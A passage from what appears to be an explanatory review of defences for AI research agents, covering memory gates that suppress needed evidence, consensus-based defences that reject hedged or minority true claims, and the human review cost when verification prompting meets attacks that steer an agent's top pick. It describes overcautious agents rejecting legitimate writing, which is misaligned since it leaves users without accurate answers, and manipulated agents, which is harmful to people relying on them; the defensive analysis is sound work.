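Lost evidence is harder to measure, because a report doesn't show what the agent never read. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) warns that gates on an agent's memory can remove evidence the agent needs and suppress legitimate history. It recommends recording the reason for each exclusion, measuring how much of the necessary evidence survives, and making removed evidence recoverable. These measures would also suit agents that do research on the web.

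Most of these defences favour claims that several sources share, so minority views are especially at risk of being rejected. Published evaluations rarely include questions on which one page is right and the majority is wrong. Cautiously written pages may also be at risk. Zhan and colleagues gave five models true claims in hedged and confident wording, and the error rate was 14.5% for the hedged versions and 6.8% for the confident ones. The difference came from two models and about 15 claims in each group, so it is weak evidence. Still, an agent told to be more sceptical might reject cautious scientific writing more readily than confident advertising.

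People also have to handle the cases that a defence leaves undecided. Suppose an organization uses verification prompting for 1,000 questions, ten of them under attack, and sends every report without a top pick to a reviewer. At the rates Luo and colleagues measured, the reviewer would receive about 124 clean questions and two attacked ones, and the prompt would prevent the attacker's pick in about one case. At three minutes per question, the review would take more than six hours. The reviewer would also need some way to recognize the two attacked questions, which may look just like the other 124.
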